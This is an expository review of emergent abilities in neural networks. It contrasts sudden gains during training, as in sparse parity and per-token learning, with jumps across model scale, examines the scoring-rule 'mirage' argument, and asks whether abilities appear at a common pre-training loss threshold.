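The first term comes from components that the network has no neurons for, and the second from components it hasn't had time to learn. The two limits are again separate, because width affects the transition times only through a logarithm. Here, more steps can help more than extra width, the reverse of the parity example. With $\beta = 0.8$, ten times the width lets the network learn about ten times as many components, while ten times the steps gives it time to learn about 18 times as many. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and components at right angles to one another, so it doesn't cover parity, and it applies to language only by analogy.

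### Skills that build on one another

Averaging over even a few dozen tasks can spread out a jump considerably. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parities of two positions each, with frequencies inversely proportional to rank. The fall in total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median parity's transition. The network tended to learn more common parities first, but the order was far from exact. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80 in this run and between −0.63 and −0.77 in four others.

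Unlike these 64 parities, real skills probably depend on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the quantization model leaves the dependencies between skills largely unexplored. Minniti and colleagues add such dependencies in hierarchical sparse parity, where the tasks form trees. The task at the root is an ordinary parity. Every other task takes the NAND of its own parity and the answer to its parent task, which is 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network receives the input bits, a label for the task and the final answer, but no information about the tree.

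A task that combines two skills can have two jumps. In a related experiment, each of 32 tasks was the NAND of a private parity and a parity shared with other tasks. A network that knows neither part does best by giving the answer 1 a probability of three-quarters, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. A network that knows one part can be certain of the answer when that part is 0, which is half the time. Otherwise, both answers are equally likely, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. On the task that Minniti and colleagues followed most closely, the network learned the private part by step 750. The loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for roughly 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared part and the loss fell to almost zero. This was a single run, but its losses agree with the calculated levels.

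The training data influenced whether the network learned a parent task before its child. When questions about the child were 1.1 times as common as questions about the parent, the network learned the child first in none of 96 comparisons. When they were five times as common, it did so in 73. Whether a network needs one skill to learn another can apparently depend on the mixture of data, so it is risky to predict learning order from the logical structure of the tasks alone.

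The total was still smooth with the added structure. Minniti and colleagues trained networks of ten widths on 504 hierarchical tasks, using three frequency distributions, and the exponents for parameters came within 6 per cent of the predictions. The exponents for training data were off by 10 to 27 per cent. They also depended heavily on which part of training was used for the fit, and the slope was always much shallower in the later half. A single power law therefore describes those training curves only loosely.

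### What happens on individual tokens

Ordinary text isn't labeled by skill, so researchers have to look for skills in the loss on individual tokens. Michaud and colleagues evaluated seven Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters excluding embeddings, on about 10 million tokens. For the six smaller models, the average loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083.

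Losses on individual tokens do not form two groups, one for learned skills and one for unlearned skills, as they would if every token needed one skill and all skills were worth the same. Losses near zero are by far the most common, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. The loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, though on some it drops at a single size.

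Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on several skills, and call such tokens "polygenic," a term from genetics. The NAND experiment shows how this could work. This idea would also explain why some benchmarks jump with scale while others improve gradually. A benchmark would jump if it depended on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same size. But the idea also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth. The sharp drops are also weak evidence, because there was only one run per model size, so some of them could be noise.

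They also tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how similarly each would change the smallest model's weights. Some groups made sense, such as tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If group size reflects how common a skill is, group size should have been proportional to rank to the power −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, but the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On multitask parity, it gave −1.1 when the correct answer was −1.4, so the agreement on language is encouraging at best.

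Published scaling exponents don't settle the question either. The quantization model predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' fit gives 0.34 for parameters, from which the model predicts 0.25 for data, close to their fitted value of 0.28. But Liu and colleagues cite a later reanalysis of the same results that gives 0.37 for data, larger than the exponent for parameters. If skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes, the two exponents should be equal, which fits the reanalysis better.

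### Looking for the hidden jumps

If predicting a token depends on several skills, the token's loss curve may hide jumps, just as the average loss curve does. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate these jumps. The weights move along many directions at once between two checkpoints, and the method estimates how much the movement along each direction changes each token's loss. It uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. Tokens whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction probably rely on the same skill.

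The researchers first tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, but didn't isolate the digits that required carrying a 1. Even in the best group, only 51 per cent of the digits required it. Grouping the digits by movement along single directions raised this to 97 per cent. About 36 per cent of the groups found this way had a jump after the ordinary loss had flattened out, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

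They then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 produced at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Many of these groups had jumps that didn't appear in the ordinary loss curves. The addition result is stronger because carrying is a known skill that the method had to recover, while English has no independent list to check the groups against. The method also takes a lot of compute and needs very frequent checkpoints, so nobody knows yet whether it would find the same kind of jumps in a large model.

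*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method at a much larger scale. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of text and code, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token of a validation set. Most of the change in a token's loss tended to happen in one limited stretch of training. The loss on the same token fell at similar times in runs with different seeds, so the timing is mostly not due to chance. Many tokens had their main drop early and progressively fewer had it later, roughly following a power law.

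The fitted curves add up to the observed total, as expected, since each was fitted to part of it. The more informative test replaced every token's own curve with one shared shape, shifted to that token's learning time. The sum still closely matched the rate at which the average loss fell. The shape of the average curve therefore depends mostly on when the drops happen, and much less on differences in how individual tokens improve. Wang and colleagues report similar matches across dataset sizes and across models from 290 million to 6 billion parameters, using more than 110 training runs.

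An S-shaped fit identifies one main drop in loss per token and smooths over any smaller gains before or after it. The results are therefore compatible with the Pythia finding that most tokens improve at several model sizes, and they don't show that each drop reflects a single indivisible skill. Still, the learning times can help speed up training. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to training examples with many tokens due to be learned in a chosen stretch of training, validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

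## Why are the two kinds of jump so often treated as one?

Jumps during training and jumps across model scale go by the same name, look alike when plotted, and are often plotted against the same horizontal axis. Papers about one kind also tend to begin with examples of the other. None of this is wrong in itself, but it makes it easy to use evidence about training time to answer a question about model size.

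### One word, one shape, one axis

When machine-learning researchers borrowed the word "emergence", it didn't specify what had to increase. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the word to the writer George Henry Lewes in 1877. The physicist Philip Anderson popularised the idea in his 1972 essay "More Is Different", on how large collections of particles behave in ways that the properties of a few particles don't reveal. In a neural network, "more" could mean more parameters, more data or more training. Berti and colleagues translate Anderson's levels of complexity into orders of magnitude of both parameters and training compute, which mixes model size with training.

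Wei and colleagues defined "emergence" in terms of model size in 2022, but other researchers went on using the word for training as well. "Phase transition", another term from physics, is also used for both. Barak and colleagues use it for the training curves of a single network, while Barez and colleagues use it for sharp changes either during training or across model scale.

The curves also look alike. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 essay by Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, begins with OpenAI's original GPT model, which suddenly got better at judging the sentiment of a sentence partway through training. It then discusses GPT-2, which had about ten times the parameters and ten times the data, followed by Wei and colleagues' comparisons of finished models, and finally grokking in one small network. The first and last examples are jumps during training, while the two in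 between involve differences in scale.

Compute makes the axes harder to separate. Barak's essay ends with the question of which tasks a model trained with $N$ operations of compute could solve that a model trained with $N/10$ could not. But there are several ways to use a tenth of the compute. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens uses about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A checkpoint of the same model after 2 billion tokens took a tenth of that to train, as did a 100-million-parameter model trained on all 20 billion. Both would appear at the same place on a compute axis, although one is an earlier version of the large model and the other is a different network.

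### Scaling examples in a paper about training

The parity paper by Barak and colleagues shows how readers could take a result about training time to be about scale. Its abstract begins with emergent phenomena that appear "as we scale up datasets, model sizes, and training times". The introduction then cites reasoning and few-shot learning (learning a task from a few examples in the prompt), which appeared as language models grew, and tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, that only models above a critical size could solve. It then gives grokking as an example in which only the running time increases.

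Barak and colleagues have a legitimate reason to use both larger models and longer training as examples. They want to show that sudden improvements can occur without any new data, so a theory about the amount of data can't fully explain them. They also state that their own analysis focuses on training time.

Barak and colleagues leave open how far real tasks contain searches like the one in parity, and they recommend studying samples, time and model size separately. They don't claim that parity explains why large language models gained few-shot learning, but a reader who remembers only the introduction and the main plot could still conclude that it does.

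### All-or-nothing scoring

The best-known argument against emergent abilities is only about model size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) dispute the claim that abilities change sharply and unpredictably "as a function of model scale". They propose that many such changes come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and the model gets each token right with probability $p$. If the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. A test that accepts only perfect answers therefore gives

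$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11, \qquad 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35, \qquad 0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.95 adds only 1.5 correct tokens per answer on average, but it makes perfect answers more than five times as common. The table also includes two weaker models. The loss per token, $-\ln p$, roughly halves from each row to the next.

| Chance of getting a token right | Loss per token | Correct tokens out of ten | Perfect answers, per cent |
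|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.89 | 4.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.64 | 0.45 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60 |

If loss falls as a power of model size, each halving of the loss requires multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor. The five models are then about evenly spaced on a logarithmic size axis. Their perfect-answer scores start near zero and then climb steeply, while the number of correct tokens rises steadily.

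Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to multiple-choice questions. If a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.45 on every question, its accuracy is zero, and raising that probability to 0.55 lifts its accuracy to 100 per cent. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

They tested the idea on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. On the longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that need correcting, the improvement looked much smoother. A small model that is right once in a thousand attempts also appears unable to do the task if the test has too few questions. When they used enough questions, every model they tested scored above chance.

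Two metrics, exact match and choosing the right option, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the abilities on BIG-Bench that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. How much this means depends partly on how common those metrics are in the benchmark. Switching to the Brier score removed the jump on some tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown one. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent emergent abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

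### How much the scoring rule can explain

The formula also limits how sharp a jump caused by scoring can be. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens, accuracy is $e^{-\ell \times \text{loss}}$, where loss is measured per token. Going from 10 to 90 per cent accuracy therefore requires the loss to fall by a factor of about 22, whatever the answer's length. If loss is a power of model size, longer answers move the accuracy curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it steeper. Longer answers look more emergent because more of the flat part of the curve falls within the range of model sizes that developers have trained.

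Berti and colleagues give three-digit addition as a striking example of a sudden gain, with accuracies of 1 per cent at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If all the questions are equally hard, the loss on a whole answer is the negative logarithm of the accuracy, which gives 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. The loss therefore falls by about 42 per cent per doubling of size between the first two models and 48 per cent between the last two. If the first rate had continued, accuracy at 175 billion parameters would have been roughly 70 per cent.

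The jump from 8 to 80 per cent is compatible with steady improvement over a 13-fold increase in size, although three points can't establish a law and the forecast is easy to make in hindsight. But the scoring rule doesn't explain why the loss on addition falls so fast. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of parameters lowers average loss by only about 5 per cent.

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale when showing the effect of more test questions, which can make a rise from 10 to nearly 100 per cent look gradual.

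Another objection is that Schaeffer and colleagues set too high a threshold when they searched BIG-Bench for jumps. Their emergence score divides the gap between a task's highest and lowest results by a typical gap between neighbouring models. According to Berti and colleagues, the threshold was 100. A task on which four models scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would have an emergence score of only 8.5, so the search would miss a jump that most people would call sudden.

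These are good reasons not to dismiss every cross-scale jump as an artefact, and some tasks also jump under scores that give partial credit. But part of the disagreement is about what counts as emergence. A large gain can be predictable from the loss. Such a gain meets Berti and colleagues' standard for a jump but not Schaeffer and colleagues' standard for a surprise.

### Parity has no smoother score to switch to

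Scoring does not explain the plateau in sparse parity. The network's answer is a single sign, so it can't be partly correct in the way a long string of tokens can. Loss and Brier score also stay almost unchanged during the plateau, along with accuracy. The loss stays near $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the Brier score near 0.25, which are the values for a network that gives each sign a probability of one-half.

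In the arithmetic tests, the smooth and abrupt measures came from the same outputs. In the parity experiments, Barak and colleagues found steady progress by looking at the network's weights. Scoring the network's answers differently couldn't have revealed that progress.

More test data would not help much either. In the exactly solvable network with 10,000 inputs per block, the relevant weights have doubled by halfway through training, but the error is only about two millionths below one-half. Reducing the sampling noise to the size of that difference would take around 60 billion test examples. Doing the same for the difference 90 per cent of the way through training would still take about 4 million.

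Barak's essay on Windows on Theory describes the parity result as "something similar" to the finding of Schaeffer and colleagues. In both cases, something gradual lies behind a sudden improvement. In practice, though, a developer can switch to a continuous score in an afternoon, while finding the right internal quantity is much harder because it usually requires knowing what the network will eventually learn. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from a finished network and then apply them to its earlier checkpoints. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective.

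### The hurdle jumper

To explain how gradual progress can look sudden, Windows on Theory compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Suppose the jumps vary around the athlete's average height with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. With an average of 90 centimetres, the athlete clears the hurdle about 2 per cent of the time. This rises to 50 per cent when the average is 100 centimetres and about 98 per cent when it is 110.

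The comparison works well for all-or-nothing scoring, because a spectator could measure the height of each jump instead of counting successes. It fits parity less well, because the athlete's muscles would have to strengthen for months while the jumps stayed at the same height. The example also follows one athlete through training, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compare different models. To match their comparison, the example would need athletes of different sizes, each tested once at the end of training.

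Barak uses the comparison to explain the scoring argument, but doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get many steps right, and one mistake can make the rest of the solution wrong. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it does so 90 per cent of the time. Someone who needs a working program or a valid proof needs the whole answer to be right, which is what the strict score measures.

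Someone also has to devise a smoother score before anyone can use it to make a forecast. Barak points out that nobody may know how to break a hard task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. In that case, even an exact forecast of a model's loss might be of little help in predicting which new tasks it will be able to do.

This argument is a strong reply to the idea that jumps caused by scoring are unimportant, but it doesn't show that anything changes abruptly inside the model. It also applies equally to later checkpoints and larger models, since the probabilities of success multiply the same way in both.

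### Evidence from one axis, claims about the other

Recent surveys still use evidence from training in the debate about scale. Berti and colleagues review emergent abilities as Wei and colleagues defined them, by model size. But when they discuss whether such abilities really exist, they cite an experiment that produced grokking in a more realistic setting, on questions that require combining several facts. They conclude that abilities really do appear suddenly during training, and that the suddenness is not a product of coarse scoring.

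That may be true of training, but Schaeffer and colleagues made no claim about training. A network can grok even if the differences between finished models come entirely from the scoring rule. The survey also discusses experiments that do vary model size, and its case against Schaeffer and colleagues is stronger without the grokking result.

Barez and colleagues make a similar argument more cautiously. They accept that the choice of metric explains some reported abilities, but argue that it doesn't explain all of them. Their evidence includes sharp changes in individual examples and internal representations during single training runs. These changes refute the general claim that neural networks never improve suddenly except under a strict metric, but they can't show whether a particular jump between 13 and 175 billion parameters would still appear under a different metric.

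Zhao's July 2026 monograph goes further and defines an ability with one parameter, $s$, that can stand for model scale, training time, context length and several other things. Using one parameter is harmless for some purposes. For example, if a hidden score grows as $a \log s + b$ and a test reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 whatever $s$ represents.

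The shared notation is misleading when an explanation depends on how one model in the sequence leads to the next. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it, so small changes can accumulate during a plateau, whereas a larger model normally starts from new random weights. The slow growth of the relevant weights can therefore explain why the next checkpoint solves parity, but it can't by itself explain why the next larger network does. Zhao discusses jumps during training in a separate section, but a reader who carries the single parameter $s$ over from the definition could easily miss this difference.

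Treating the two kinds of jump together is also harmless in a general warning that tests can miss abilities that appear later, as long as the warning matches each risk to the right test. Barez and colleagues do this well when they say that testing intermediate checkpoints offers limited assurance about the final model, and that scaling laws fitted to small models offer limited insight into larger ones.

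### New releases are not just larger models

Public discussion also treats successive products as points on a scaling curve, even though developers often change the data, training methods and size at once. GPT-2 differed from GPT in both parameter count and training data, and current models differ from their predecessors in more ways.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article from the AI company Anthropic, that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In that second stage, models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two products could therefore have the same pre-training loss and very different abilities.

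Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), estimates how much models improve for reasons that pre-training loss doesn't capture. Perplexity is another way of expressing that loss. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did at the frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, but it suggests that a sudden gain from one release to the next could easily come from better post-training. Such a gain would be neither a cross-scale jump nor the end of a plateau in pre-training.

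### From parity to a surprise in the next larger model

A network learning parity shows no progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeds. Because language models are also neural networks, it is tempting to conclude that the next larger model may suddenly gain an ability that the current one lacks.

The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the premise, because the standard parity curve comes from a network of fixed size. To reach a conclusion about a larger model, one would also have to show that it leaves the plateau sooner, trains for longer or has capacity that the smaller model lacks. The evidence from parity is mixed. With fresh data, adding neurons beyond a modest number barely shortened the plateau, but with a fixed dataset, some wide networks succeeded where narrow ones failed.

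The parity curve does support a warning about the rest of the same run. If a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability after 80 per cent of its training and doesn't find it, the model could still acquire it before training ends. Testing later checkpoints, including the final one, is a sensible precaution even if the developer doesn't plan to build a larger model.

### From smooth scaling to smooth training

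A reader of Schaeffer and colleagues might make the opposite mistake and reason that if abilities improve smoothly with model size under a continuous metric, they must also improve smoothly during training. A few widely spaced checkpoints would then seem to be enough.

But finished models can improve smoothly with size even if each one jumped during training, as in the first table of invented accuracies. The same is true when the score is continuous. Suppose three finished models have losses per digit of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.05. Each could have spent the first half of its training guessing among the ten digits, with a loss of 2.3, and then reached its final loss within a few hundred steps.

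Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss changes smoothly with the number of parameters. They make no such assumption about training steps, and their tests on GPT-3 and LaMDA use finished models. To find out whether an ability arrived gradually during training, a researcher has to measure a continuous score at closely spaced checkpoints of the same run. Even that can miss progress, as in parity, where the loss stays flat while the weights change.

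## Do models of different sizes gain an ability at the same training loss?

A small model trained for a long time can reach the same pre-training loss as a large model trained briefly. If the two have the same abilities, size and training time affect those abilities only by changing the loss. Sudden gains in ability, both during training and across model sizes, would then happen where the loss falls below a fixed value.

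Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, turn this idea into a definition. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the threshold, performance above chance is

$$\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

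where $f$ rises as the loss falls.

Such a threshold is a line of constant loss on a plot of model size against training tokens. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with fitted constants $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$ and $B = 410.7$, gives the shape the line would have. Suppose an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 on their data.

| Training tokens | Smallest model with the ability | Compute, operations |
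|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 8.9 billion parameters | $5.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 300 billion | 2.5 billion | $4.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 billion | $7.3 \times 10^{21}$ |

The loss account implies that a model with fewer than about 340 million parameters would never gain the ability, because the size term alone would keep its loss above 2.2. Above that size, the number of training tokens needed to gain the ability falls steeply as models get larger. The 8.9-billion-parameter model needs a tenth as many tokens as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

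That is a strong claim, since extra width barely shortened the plateau on parity with fresh data. Plotting ability against loss can test it. If language models of every size gained an ability after the same number of tokens, the larger ones would have a lower loss at that moment, and their curves wouldn't line up on the plot.

### The OPT models

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), using six of Meta's OPT language models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Meta trained all six on the same 300 billion tokens with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. At each checkpoint, Xia and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text and average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 is a loss of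 about 2.1.

The accuracy curves of the different model sizes largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity but separated on every other axis. Larger models were more accurate after the same number of tokens, while smaller models, except the very smallest, were more accurate for the same compute.

Xia and colleagues also picked out six tasks on which accuracy jumped between finished models. During training, accuracy on these tasks fluctuated a lot but grew gradually, the reverse of the parity pattern, in which accuracy jumps within a single run. The gaps between model sizes probably explain much of the jump between finished models. The two largest models have 30 and 175 billion parameters, with none in between. But the 175-billion-parameter model passed through all the intermediate losses during training, and Xia and colleagues had a checkpoint about every 8 billion tokens for most of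 the run.

The growth was gradual, but average accuracy on the six tasks rose much faster once perplexity fell below 8. In the two largest models, the perplexities of the right and wrong answers also began to move apart at that point. An average over many questions could hide sudden gains on individual questions if these came at different times.

Xia and colleagues generated text to which the smallest model assigned a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was mostly grammatical but described implausible things. Models of different sizes diverged on this text even when their overall perplexity was the same.

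### Four benchmarks with a threshold

Du and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of English and Chinese text. The models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters were trained on 3 trillion tokens each, and the model with 32 billion parameters was trained on 2.5 trillion. The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. The three models' scores fell on a single curve for each benchmark when plotted against loss, but for most benchmarks they did not fall on a single curve when plotted against compute.

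On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, the school maths problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. They form two similar pairs, so the agreement between their thresholds is less striking than it would be for four unrelated benchmarks. Still, scores on the exam questions and the maths problems began to improve at about the same loss, though the two have little in common in format.

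To check whether the scoring rule caused the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. Both still showed the threshold. The Brier score also improved before the loss reached it, but this early improvement doesn't require any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and it can lower this to 0.75 by giving each option a quarter, whatever the question. The models scored below 0.75 only after the loss fell below the threshold.

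The continuous measures covered only the exam benchmarks, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain some of the flat stretch on GSM8K. A GSM8K answer counts only if the final number is right, which usually takes several steps. RACE, a reading test with a prompt format similar to that of the exams, was among the eight benchmarks that improved from the start. This suggests that the flat stretch on the exams didn't come from models first having to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is harder than RACE.

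Performance on the four benchmarks climbed gradually once loss fell below the threshold, so Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve. Xia and colleagues found something similar at a perplexity of 8, although they call their result smooth growth and Du and colleagues call theirs emergence. Such a bend produces a large jump between model sizes if one model finishes training with a loss just above the threshold and the next finishes far below it.

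### Checkpoints and finished models

Most of these measurements come from checkpoints partway through long runs. Such a checkpoint has a higher loss than a model whose learning-rate schedule ended at that point, because its weight updates are still large and keep overshooting the minimum.

The effect is large enough to distort comparisons. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of a larger model. Shrinking the learning rate properly in every run cut the prediction's squared error by 98 per cent.

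If abilities depend only on loss, however, a checkpoint with a higher loss should lie earlier on the same curve. To test this, Du and colleagues trained 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each had a learning-rate schedule that ended when its run did. The finished models also largely fell on common curves. But all 28 stayed close to chance on the four hard benchmarks, so the evidence that improvement begins at a loss of 2.2 comes only from checkpoints of three runs.

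Small models are harder to tune, which can distort comparisons by size. Plotting against loss also reduces this problem. Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. Only 7.9 per cent of settings did for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent for models with 134 million. Equally careless tuning at every size will hurt the small models most, which could exaggerate a jump in ability between sizes or even create one.

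### A sharp jump at nearly the same loss

The benchmark scores in these studies changed over many checkpoints. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, instead tested the loss account on an ability that arrives suddenly. They trained four transformers, ranging from 212,000 to 10.7 million parameters, on sequences of points in five dimensions. Each sequence has its own fixed rule, a rotation or reflection that turns one point into the next.

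Each training example mixes together segments of several sequences, and a label before each segment identifies its sequence. The labels are reassigned in every example, so a model can't memorise them. When a label reappears, the model has to recall which sequence it belongs to and predict that sequence's next point.

The error on this first point stayed high for a long time and then dropped sharply. Larger models reached the drop after fewer examples. But when Daniels and colleagues plotted the error against the average loss on held-out sequences, all four sizes reached the drop at nearly the same loss, a mean squared error of about 0.065. In one set of tests, the smallest model reached it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

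The models also differed in batch size. The smallest trained on batches of 2,048 examples and the 2.4-million-parameter model on batches of 512, so after the same number of examples the smallest had been updated only a quarter as many times. This may explain some of its delay. Comparing the models at equal loss reduces this problem.

The match also follows partly from the definition of the loss, which includes recall errors. A model that can't recall a sequence has a squared error of about 1 on the first point after a label. An example has 251 positions, so five failed recalls add about 0.02 to its average loss. So no model, whatever its size, could get close to the lowest possible loss without learning to recall.

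Even this one task had two thresholds. The models learned to predict the second point after a label at a loss slightly above 0.1, before they learned to predict the first. For the second point, they could work out which sequence had resumed from the first point, without using the label. When Daniels and colleagues pruned a trained model down to the connections needed for each prediction, the two sets of connections did not overlap.

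### Same loss, different data

Xia and colleagues and Du and colleagues each compared models trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the match extends beyond that, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. It compared models that differed in one respect, such as architecture or training data, and looked at how their loss on general text related to their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

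Model size, context length and the optimiser settings they tried barely affected this relationship. The tokenizer and architecture had little effect. Changing the training data shifted the relationship substantially, as three of their models show. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba is a different kind of network. C4 is a large collection of web text, and FineWeb-Edu is web text filtered for educational value.

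| Model | Training data | Average loss on general text | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Llama, 417 million | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, 421 million | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The two Llama models are equally good at predicting general text, but the one trained on educational text has a much lower loss on the benchmark answers. On MMLU alone, its loss is 2.24 and the other model's is 5.33. Mamba and Llama hardly differ when trained on the same data. A threshold such as 2.2 therefore applies only to models trained on a particular dataset. The threshold also depends on the tokenizer, since longer tokens are harder to predict. Mayilvahanan and colleagues correct for this by measuring loss per byte of text.

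Their results don't show where accuracy rises above chance. The loss on correct answers fell smoothly even on a benchmark where Mamba never beat random guessing. As Du and colleagues point out in their reply to Xia and colleagues, the probability a model assigns to the right answer can rise while the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones rise too.

Newer work mostly supports the match, within the same limits. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of stretching a limited dataset, at several model sizes. Plotted against loss, average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve across all the runs. For GSM8K and other benchmarks on which the models scored near zero, the paper uses the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, so it does not address whether there is a threshold. Lourie and colleagues call the match the "perplexity-capability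 correspondence" and assume it in their own experiments, as long as the training data stay fixed. They also cite their earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably.

### After pre-training

All of these comparisons concern models straight out of pre-training, and further training can weaken the match. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay. It reports that a 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.61 with the lowest weight decay tested and 2.71 with the highest. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, the model with the higher loss performed noticeably better. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found no effect of weight decay, but they tried a narrower range and didn't fine-tune.

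This matters more now than when Xia and colleagues studied OPT, because developers put much more work into the later stages of training. It also matters for policy. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures the loss on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76.

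Pre-training loss can't fully explain this apparent threshold, because the models that solved the problems had also gone through reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength after pre-training, but the later stage can add a lot. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. Ivanov estimated how fast open-weight models improve at a fixed perplexity and got much the same result whether the perplexity came from code or web text. But developers use different test data, so a limit of 0.76 at one company would not mean the same thing at another.

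### What the average leaves out

Average loss is also a poor guide to rare skills. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss falls by only 0.00005. Two models could therefore have the same loss to three decimal places even though only one has the skill. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with equal validation loss can differ on benchmarks, and argues that some tokens reveal more than others about a given ability.

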